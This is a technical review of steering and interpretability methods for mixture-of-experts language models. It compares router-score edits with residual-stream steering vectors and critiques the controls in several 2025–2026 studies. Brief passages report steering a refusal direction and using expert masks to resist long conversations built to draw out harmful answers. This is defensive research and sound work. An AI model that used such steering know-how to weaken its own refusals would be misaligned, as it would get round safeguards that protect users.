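
In many layers, the model may not need the particular experts that the router selects. *UniPool* (2026) replaced the router with random selection in one layer at a time in the deeper half of several models. In Qwen1.5-MoE, this reduced average accuracy from 67.9% to 66.3%. The model still had its shared expert and all its other layers, so a single layer's routing may have had little influence on the answers. Even so, the small loss means that evidence that certain experts contributed to an answer does not show that the answer depended on the router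 selecting them.

Yoon and colleagues found that the choice of experts matters on a minority of tokens. They sorted tokens by the average probability that the sampled alternative expert sets gave to the correct next token. On 79% of tokens in Qwen3-30B-A3B, this average was above 90%, and the best alternative improved on the router's set by only 0.2 percentage points. On the hardest 7%, the gap between the router's set and the best of the 32 alternatives was 20 points at the last layer, 11 at the first and 13 at a middle one. The gap also appeared at the last layer of gpt-oss-20b (12 points), OLMoE (21) and DeepSeek-V2-Lite (25).

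Their explanation is that training never compares different sets of experts on the same token. The loss gives the router no signal about experts that did not run, and the penalty for uneven use depends only on how much each expert is used overall.

To test whether a router could learn to choose better, they retrained only the last layer's router, which holds less than 0.001% of the parameters. For each hard token they sampled alternative sets of experts, and where one gave a lower loss they trained the router to prefer it. On two sets of competition mathematics problems, the retrained Qwen3 and gpt-oss-20b were slightly more likely to solve a problem within a given number of attempts. The experts had not changed, so some of the original errors came from the choice of experts. However, the improvement on hard tokens was uneven. On solutions written by the original Qwen3, the retrained router's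 set was the best of the 33 more often than before (1.9% against 0.6%), but the average probability of the correct token on the hardest tokens fell from 37.5% to 35.0%. The two groups of tokens differ slightly, because retraining the router also changes the alternatives used for sorting, but the figures don't suggest a large gain in next-token prediction.

Given these results, a patch that recovers an answer by restoring a selected expert's contribution shows only that the expert helped under the routing that occurred. Another expert might have done as well or better, so establishing that a fact "is in" expert 69 would also require testing the experts that the router did not select.

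Hu, Zhai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Awakening Dormant Experts* that routers favour experts that handle common patterns, and that experts with rare knowledge often go unused on the tokens that need them. They call these unused experts dormant, and argue that the model gives a false answer as a result, even though it contains the true one.

Their method scores each expert's importance in advance. They take 1,000 tokens of web text and keep the 10% with the highest loss. For each of these tokens on which the router selected a given expert, they remove that expert, rescale the remaining gate weights to compensate, and record the rise in loss. The expert's score is the average rise. When the model answers a question, they add a tenth of each expert's score (rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within each layer) to its gate probability and select the experts with the highest totals. They also move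 some selections from layers that seem less sensitive to hard tokens to layers that seem more sensitive, which keeps the total number of experts about the same.

Averaged over six measures of factual accuracy, the results were:

| Model | Standard routing | With the method | Random experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48.0 | 50.0 | 44.0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 38.1 | 43.6 | 34.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 33.6 | 35.5 | 31.0 |

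Changing which experts run can improve factual answers without running more experts. Scores on general reasoning tests stayed about the same, except for school mathematics on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which fell from 20.0 to 17.5. Most of DeepSeek's large gain came from two of the three measures on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Its score on TriviaQA's trivia questions fell slightly. Hu and colleagues set the strength of the bonus using part of TruthfulQA.

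The evidence for dormant experts is much weaker than the evidence for the gains. The importance score uses only tokens for which the router selected the expert, so it can't show that the expert would have helped on other tokens. The sample is also small. In Qwen3, 100 hard tokens with eight selections each give 800 selections per layer, or about six per expert on average, and some experts may have none.

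The bonus is also the same for every token. Hu and colleagues describe it as a slight push that matters only when the router is uncertain. But the bonus can be as large as 0.1, while the average gate probability among 128 experts is 0.008. If the method works as their formula is written, a high-scoring expert would run on most tokens in its layer, whether or not they require rare knowledge, acting more like an extra shared expert than a specialist.

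The random baseline doesn't show whether the gains come from the knowledge of particular experts, because it replaces all of the router's choices and would be expected to do worse. A better control would keep the same bonuses but shuffle them among the experts in each layer. If shuffled bonuses gave similar gains, the cause would be some general effect of altered routing. Hu and colleagues attribute some corrected answers to expert knowledge. For example, they credit neuroscience experts when the model stops repeating that people use 10% of their brains. They did not patch or remove those experts on that question, so the explanation is a guess about what the experts contain.

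## Does steering work, through the residual stream or through the router?

Hu and colleagues steered their models through the router by adding a bonus to the gate probabilities of chosen experts. The older method adds a steering vector to the residual stream. Both can change what an MoE model writes, but a strong edit of either kind can also disrupt the model in ways that have little to do with the edit's target. A result therefore means little without the right comparison.

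### Four places to intervene

A researcher can edit an MoE layer in four places, which differ in what they can change within that layer:

| Place of the edit | Which experts run | Gate weights | What the experts receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream before the router | can change | can change | changes |
| The layer's output | no change | no change | no change |
| One expert's output | no change | no change | no change |
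| Router scores | can change | can change | no change |

Adding a vector to the output of layer 20 is the same as adding it to the residual stream that enters layer 21. It doesn't affect layer 20, but it can change which experts process each token from layer 21 onwards. An edit to one expert's output is narrower because it acts only on tokens routed to that expert.

Changing the router scores does not change the experts' input, so the layer can only select and reweight the vectors its experts compute from that input. If no expert's output for a given token favours "Paris", no change to the scores can make the layer favour it. A steering vector can, because the researcher chooses its direction and length. Router edits also have no effect on a shared expert in the same layer.

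### Removing and swapping concepts

The lenses supply directions to steer along. Leaving aside the final normalization, the J-lens score of a word `t` at layer `l` is a dot product between the state and a fixed vector:

`score of t = W_U[t] · (J_l · h) = d_t · h, with d_t = J_lᵀ · W_U[t]`

The vector `d_t` is the word's lens direction at that layer. For the R-lens, which changes how derivatives pass backwards, the R-lens matrix takes the place of `J_l`. For the logit lens, `d_t` is simply the word's row of the output matrix. Once the researcher has scaled `d_t` to length 1, removing the concept means subtracting the part of the state that lies along it:

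`h_new = h − (d_t · h) · d_t`

A swap also adds the same amount along another word's direction:

`h_new = h − (d_Mars · h) · d_Mars + (d_Mars · h) · d_Earth`

Swapping one concept for another is a stricter test than removing it. If a model is naming the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun, removing "Mars" should make "red" less likely, but so would almost any damage to the model. Swapping in "Earth" should make the model answer "blue". Gurnee and colleagues made such swaps successfully on Claude, but its architecture is undisclosed, so the result may not apply to mixture-of-experts models.

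In an MoE model, removing a concept shifts the router's scores, as any other steering edit does, so it can also change which experts run.

The R-lens developers ran a removal test on 30 two-step questions like the one about Mars. They removed the direction for the unspoken word at the second-to-last token of the prompt. They tested R-lens, J-lens and logit-lens directions separately, removing each from the first half of the layers in one run and from all layers in another. The model answered each question eight times before the removal and eight times after, and another language model marked the answers.

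| MoE model | Removal from the first half of layers | Removal from all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | no clear R-lens advantage | R-lens directions cost the most accuracy |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | no clear R-lens advantage | R-lens directions cost the most accuracy |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | R-lens directions cost the most accuracy | R-lens directions cost the most accuracy, by an especially wide margin |

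The two exceptions are in the early layers, where the R-lens should help most. In those layers of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the R-lens recovered more of the hidden words than the J-lens, but its directions affected the answer no more than the J-lens's did. A hidden word may be readable at an early layer before the model uses it.

The test also has no control for general damage. The amount removed depends on how much of the state lies along each direction, so removing a direction that overlaps with something common to all states would do more harm. Removing an equal amount along an unrelated word's direction would have ruled this out. The developers also don't describe holding the routing fixed, so some of the losses may come from rerouting.

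Researchers have developed steering vectors for traits such as sentiment, persona and truthfulness, mostly on dense models. In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) found that a layer-wide refusal direction worked in three MoE models, that single experts recovered part of its effect, and that routing frequency poorly predicted which experts mattered. This suggests that steering vectors can work despite expert selection, but other traits may behave differently.

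### Switching experts on and off

SteerMoE, a method that Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, works through the router. One of their aims was to make models answer from a supplied document instead of from memory. They took questions from a reading-comprehension dataset and presented each one twice, with and without the passage that contains the answer. Then they counted how often each expert ran on the question's tokens, which are the same in both versions:

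`Δ_i = (share of tokens sent to expert i with the passage) − (share without it)`

An expert that runs on 40% of question tokens with the passage and 15% without it has a `Δ` of 0.25. To make the model rely on the document, they switch on the experts with the most positive values and switch off those with the most negative ones. They do this at each token by moving the scores to just beyond the extremes:

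`switched on: s_i = (highest score) + 0.01`

`switched off: s_i = (lowest score) − 0.01`

The router then selects its top `k` experts and computes gate weights as usual. Fayyaz and colleagues call the change minimal because the other selected experts keep contributing, but its size depends on the layer. Suppose the scores are 2, 1, 0 and −1, the router selects two experts, and the researcher switches on the fourth, raising its score to 2.01. The fourth expert now runs with a weight of 0.50, the second drops out, and the first expert's weight falls from 0.73 to 0.50. Switching on `k` experts in one layer would push out all of the router's own choices. *Routes of Reasoning* (2026), which edits router scores in four MoE models, including Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, likewise activates at most `k` experts in any layer.

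They tested five kinds of question on which a faithful answer differs from a remembered or guessed one, and added an ordinary reading test as a control. The scores are percentages of faithful answers, before and after steering:

| Test | Qwen3-30B-A3B | gpt-oss-120b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents that contradict each other | 28 → 45 | 74 → 88 | 40 → 45 |
| Document with the answer removed | 47 → 59 | 37 → 43 | 26 → 38 |
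| Document with altered facts | 52 → 57 | 35 → 42 | 68 → 70 |
| Altered trivia facts | 81 → 85 | 52 → 64 | 82 → 82 |
| One altered sentence | 81 → 97 | 83 → 97 | 97 → 94 |
| Control: ordinary reading questions | 95 → 95 | 95 → 98 | 84 → 83 |

Steering raised 13 of the 15 faithfulness scores, by up to 17 points, and barely changed the control. A faithful answer here is one that follows the document, even when the document is wrong. When a document stated that Google developed the iPod, the unedited Qwen3 answered "Apple" and the steered model answered "Google".

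These scores compare the steered model with the unedited one, so they show that the edit worked but not why. The chosen experts might help the model use documents. Or they might run more often whenever a long text comes before the question, and forcing them might change the answers for some other reason.

### Why an edit needs a sham

An experiment by Chen and colleagues, who had estimated a model's internal state from its routing records, shows how misleading an edit can be without a control. Three of their named readings on gpt-oss-20b track solutions that split a problem into cases, and solutions that never finish tend to score high on them. In each of layers 8 to 19, they looked for experts that would push the state further along this combined direction `d` than the layer's current mixture did:

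`advantage of expert i = (E_i(x) − f(x)) · d`

Raising the router scores of the two experts with the largest advantage in each layer reduced the model's accuracy on ten competition mathematics problems, each attempted 16 times, from 38.1% to zero. Of the attempts, 98% ran to the length limit.

Chen and colleagues also ran a sham edit of the same strength on unrelated experts, and it reduced accuracy just as much. The fall in accuracy is therefore not evidence that the targeted experts have a special role in reasoning.

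The model failed differently under the two edits. With the targeted edit, it worked through one numbered case after another. On one problem it went from "Case 72" to "Case 86", while with the sham edit it repeated a single sentence. One attempt with the targeted edit contained 100 case headings, and none of the 160 sham attempts contained any. The unedited model wrote a few case headings in only 7 of its 160 attempts. This is good evidence that the targeted edit pushed the model in the predicted direction, because general damage did not produce the same pattern.

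The sham edit has to be as strong as the real one, since a weaker sham would do less damage and make the targeted experts look special. Using the same bonus for both does not guarantee that they disrupt the model equally. A bonus of 0.5 brings in an expert that is 0.4 below the cut-off but not one that is 2 below it, so if the targeted experts were usually closer to being selected than the sham ones, the real edit would change the expert set more often.

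A sham also can't replace the unedited model as a baseline. Chen and colleagues found five experts that wrong solutions used more than right ones, mostly in the middle of a solution, and lowered their scores. On 12 problems with 16 attempts each, the results were:

| Edit | Correct attempts out of 192 (approximate) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73 | 38.0% |
| Lower the five experts | 78 | 40.6% |
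| Sham of equal strength | 69 | 35.9% |

The edit produced nine more correct attempts than the sham but only five more than no edit, so nearly half of the apparent benefit comes from the sham making results worse. A gain of five attempts out of 192 could easily be chance. The effect on length is clearer, since the edit shortened solutions by 46 tokens on average and the sham lengthened them by 48. These results come from one model at its lowest reasoning setting, and only a narrow range of strengths worked.

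The same problem affects a result from Athmaram and colleagues, who forced tokens onto the expert path associated with a concept. On Qwen1.5-MoE, forcing the path for religion made religious words 3.2 times as likely as forcing a random path did. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite it had no effect, which they tentatively attribute to the model's many small routed experts and its shared experts. On OLMoE, religious words became likelier than with a random path but no likelier than in the unedited model, and they report the same for Qwen. A high ratio can therefore result from the random path lowering the probability of those words.

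### Learning which scores to change

The method of te Lintelo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MASCing*, finds the experts by optimization instead of counting:

1. Record the router scores at every layer for prompts on which the model does and does not show a behaviour. Train a small recurrent network to predict the behaviour from these scores.
2. Keep that network fixed and give every expert in the model an adjustable constant. Tune the constants until adding them to the recorded scores makes the network predict the desired behaviour. A penalty on their size drives most of them towards zero, and those that remain below 0.1 are dropped. The result is called a mask.
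3. Add the mask to the real model's scores on the prompt's tokens, scaled by a strength `α` and by the usual spread of scores in each layer. The tokens the model then writes use normal routing.

One of their aims was to stop models from giving personal opinions on political questions. They used survey questions with phrasings such as "Which option do you personally choose, and why?" and counted how often the model took no position:

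| Model | No position, unedited | No position, with mask | Rise in other questions declined | Change in benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 46.4% | 63.6% | 0.5 points | −3.1 points |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 34.3% | 78.1% | 0.8 points | −4.1 points |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 26.4% | 75.7% | 4.5 points | −3.8 points |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20.2% | 84.3% | 4.3 points | −4.0 points |
| Average | 31.8% | 75.4% | 2.5 points | −3.8 points |

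Phi-3.5-MoE is a Microsoft model that selects 2 of 16 experts per layer. The last column averages tests of general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. The masks greatly changed the target behaviour and affected unrelated questions only slightly, but they reduced every model's general ability somewhat. The share of other questions declined rose only slightly, partly because te Lintelo and colleagues considered only settings that kept the rise within 5 points on a separate set of prompts.

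Their controls are the most thorough of the router studies. When they moved the mask's values to random experts anywhere in the model, the effect disappeared (33.8% on Phi and 19.4% on Qwen3). When they shuffled the values only among experts in the same layer, Phi still reached 58.9% and Qwen3 reached 27.6%, so about 56% of the gain remained on Phi but only about 12% on Qwen3. On Phi, it seems to matter more which layers the mask disturbs than which experts it favours. One reason may be that Phi has only 16 experts per layer, while Qwen3 has 128, so a shuffled value is much more likely to land on a similar or identical expert in Phi.

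The mask's effect on Qwen3 was also abrupt. At strengths up to 0.75, the model took no position on about 21% of questions, the same as without the mask, but at 1.25 it took no position on 91%. At 1.5, the share of harmless questions it declined had risen by 50 percentage points, and at 2, about 22% of its answers were incoherent. This fits the way experts switch at a particular strength, which differs from token to token. A fixed mask is selective only while it is strong enough to reroute the political prompts but too weak to reroute the others.

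Te Lintelo and colleagues also compared the masks directly with SteerMoE on keeping a model's answers safe through long conversations designed to draw out harmful ones. Across seven models, the average success rate was 52.5% without steering, 58.4% with SteerMoE and 83.9% with the masks. When they used the masks to choose the experts but forced those experts in, the rate was 69.0%, so both the choice of experts and the gentler edit seem to help. However, they describe SteerMoE as setting scores to plus or minus infinity, which is much harsher than the formula Fayyaz and colleagues give. If the comparison used that harsher version, it understates what SteerMoE can do.

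### Steering towards the experts used for English

Models route different languages most similarly in their middle layers. Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) found this in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* by comparing translations of the same passages in four models. Models understood a language better when its middle-layer routing was closer to that of English. In OLMoE, the correlation between a language's distance from English routing and its reading score was between −0.80 and −0.95 in every middle layer.

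Similar routing may be a result of a model understanding a language well, rather than a cause. Such a model probably gives sentences in that language similar states to their English versions, and similar states go to similar experts. To test for a causal effect, the study identified experts that ran much more often on English mathematics, or on English medical text, than on general English text. It then raised those experts' scores in the middle layers while the model answered questions in other languages. The edit either added half the standard deviation of the layer's scores or forced the experts to be selected, in the style of SteerMoE.

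| Model | Experts raised (mathematics / medicine) | Mathematics, ten languages | Medicine, 13 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 22 / 23 | 76.4% → 78.0% | 68.2% → 69.1% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 12 / 2 | 57.5% → 58.9% | 57.8% → 58.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 9 / 6 | 68.9% → 71.5% | 63.8% → 64.5% |

The gains are small but appear in all six averages. Individual languages vary a lot. Swahili mathematics rose by 9.6 points on gpt-oss-20b, while Thai fell by 4.4 on Qwen3. For Bengali mathematics, the paper's opening illustration gives a rise from 77.6% to 82.4%, but its table of results for Qwen3 gives a rise from 77.6% to 79.6%. The two final scores differ by seven correct answers out of 250.

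English mathematics scores fell by 0.4 to 2.4 points on all three models, even though the edit activated the experts that English mathematics uses most. The edit mainly adds these experts on tokens that the router would not have sent to them. On gpt-oss-20b, an expert that normally ran on as few as 35% of English mathematics tokens ran on all of them after the edit.

Most of the other edits that Bandarkar and colleagues tried made the models worse, including switching off experts and steering slightly outside the middle layers. They chose the layers from the routing data, but they also tuned the threshold for picking experts and the type and strength of the edit for each model and task. If they tuned these on the test questions, the results are somewhat inflated, which could matter for gains of one or two points.

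A second group looked at depth more closely in a single model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, found experts that ran mostly for one language and blocked them in the early, middle or late layers. They then tested the model on mathematics in that language. The averages over eight languages were:

| Layers where they blocked the language's experts | Accuracy | Answers in the expected language |
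|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 90.9% |
| Early | 73.1% | 92.0% |
| Middle | 83.6% | 90.6% |
| Late | 78.4% | 56.9% |

Blocking the early experts damaged understanding, with Swahili accuracy falling from 54.8% to 6.8%. Blocking the late experts mainly changed the language of the answer. For French, the share of answers in French fell from 88.0% to 3.6%, while accuracy rose slightly, from 86.4% to 88.0%. Blocking another language's experts, a useful control, had little effect.

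They conclude that the middle layers work independently of language. But the middle layers also contain the fewest language-specific experts, so blocking those experts removes less there. Separating the two explanations would require blocking equal numbers of experts at each depth.

They then raised the scores of shared experts in the middle layers, in proportion to how strongly each one was associated with English or Chinese. On a set of mathematics problems in six other languages, steering towards English raised average accuracy from 80.8% to 82.7%, and steering towards Chinese raised it to 81.5%. Steering in early or late layers lowered accuracy. The score for each language is a multiple of 0.8 points, which suggests 125 questions per language. If so, the gain from steering towards English is 14 more correct answers out of 750, nine of them in Swahili.

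Chen, Cai and colleagues argue that steering works best between related languages, since French, Spanish and Swahili share a script with English and gained the most. But German, a close relative of English, gained nothing, while Bengali gained 0.8 points. With so few questions, the pattern across languages is mostly guesswork.

### Small models with cosine routers

*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* reports much larger effects, in models with 76 to 84 million parameters. Each layer has 1,024 tiny experts, each of which reads one direction of the state and writes one direction. The router maps a token's state to a point in a 64-dimensional space and picks the four experts whose own points lie at the smallest angle to it. Steering moves the token's point towards a chosen expert's point before the router chooses:

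`position_new = normalize(position + λ · position of the expert)`

Steering towards an expert that promotes words about time raised the combined probability of such words by a median of 321% over 44 prompts, and it rose on all but one. For geographical words the median rise was 56%. These percentages depend heavily on the starting probability, since a rise from 0.1% to 0.42% is also a gain of 320%. On prompts that already favoured words about time, the probability rose from 17% to 49%, which is a large absolute increase.

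Blocking the time expert lowered the probability of time words by 34%, and blocking the geography expert lowered the probability of place words by 23%. Blocking a random expert had no effect, but this is a weak control. The router selects 4 of 1,024 experts, so a random one would almost never have run. Blocking another expert that did run would have been a better control.

Steering towards two experts at once worked well only when they were in different layers. The time expert and a geography expert are in the same layer, and combining them cut the gain for time words from 567% to 41%. When the time expert was combined with a number expert three layers later, the gain was still 513%. This is probably because moving a token's point changes its angle to every expert in the layer, so two edits in the same layer compete for the same four places.

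The cosine router is not essential, because a model with a linear router could also be steered by adding a bonus to one expert's score. The experts' simplicity probably matters more. An expert that writes a single direction has one effect on the output, whereas a full-sized expert in Mixtral or Qwen3 can write many directions. It is unclear how much of this would apply to large models.

### How the two levers compare

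Router edits are more constrained than steering vectors, but that does not make them precise. *RouterInterp* found that experts in large models seem to handle unrelated inputs, so forcing the router to select an expert for one role also brings in its other roles. A steering vector can also carry unintended content, but a researcher can remove a known part of it, for example by subtracting another direction. Changing an expert's router score cannot bring in only part of that expert.

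| | Steering vector in the residual stream | Edit to the router's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Response to strength | smooth until an expert switches | little change until an expert switches, then a jump |
| Selectivity | depends on what else the direction encodes | depends on what else the expert does |
| Measured side effects | the R-lens test measured only lost accuracy on its target questions | from almost none on SteerMoE's reading control to about 4 points of general accuracy for MASCing |
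| Rerouting | an accidental by-product, in the same layer and later ones | the purpose of the edit in its own layer, accidental in later ones |

Steering through either the residual stream or the router can accidentally change which experts later layers use, because both methods change the state that later routers receive. The experiments described here did not hold later routing fixed, so their results combine the effect of the chosen experts with that of any later routing changes.

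None of the results above for faithfulness, political neutrality or multilingual questions includes a steering vector for comparison. te Lintelo and colleagues left steering vectors out, saying that these methods "have no implementation for MoEs". But adding a vector to the residual stream requires no special implementation, and Marbut and colleagues did so on gpt-oss-20b and Mixtral, two of the seven models in the MASCing tests. The direct comparison with SteerMoE is between two router edits. Scores from separate papers can't replace a direct comparison of steering vectors and router edits, because the papers use different models, behaviours and strengths, and a vector's length and a bonus to a router score have no common unit.
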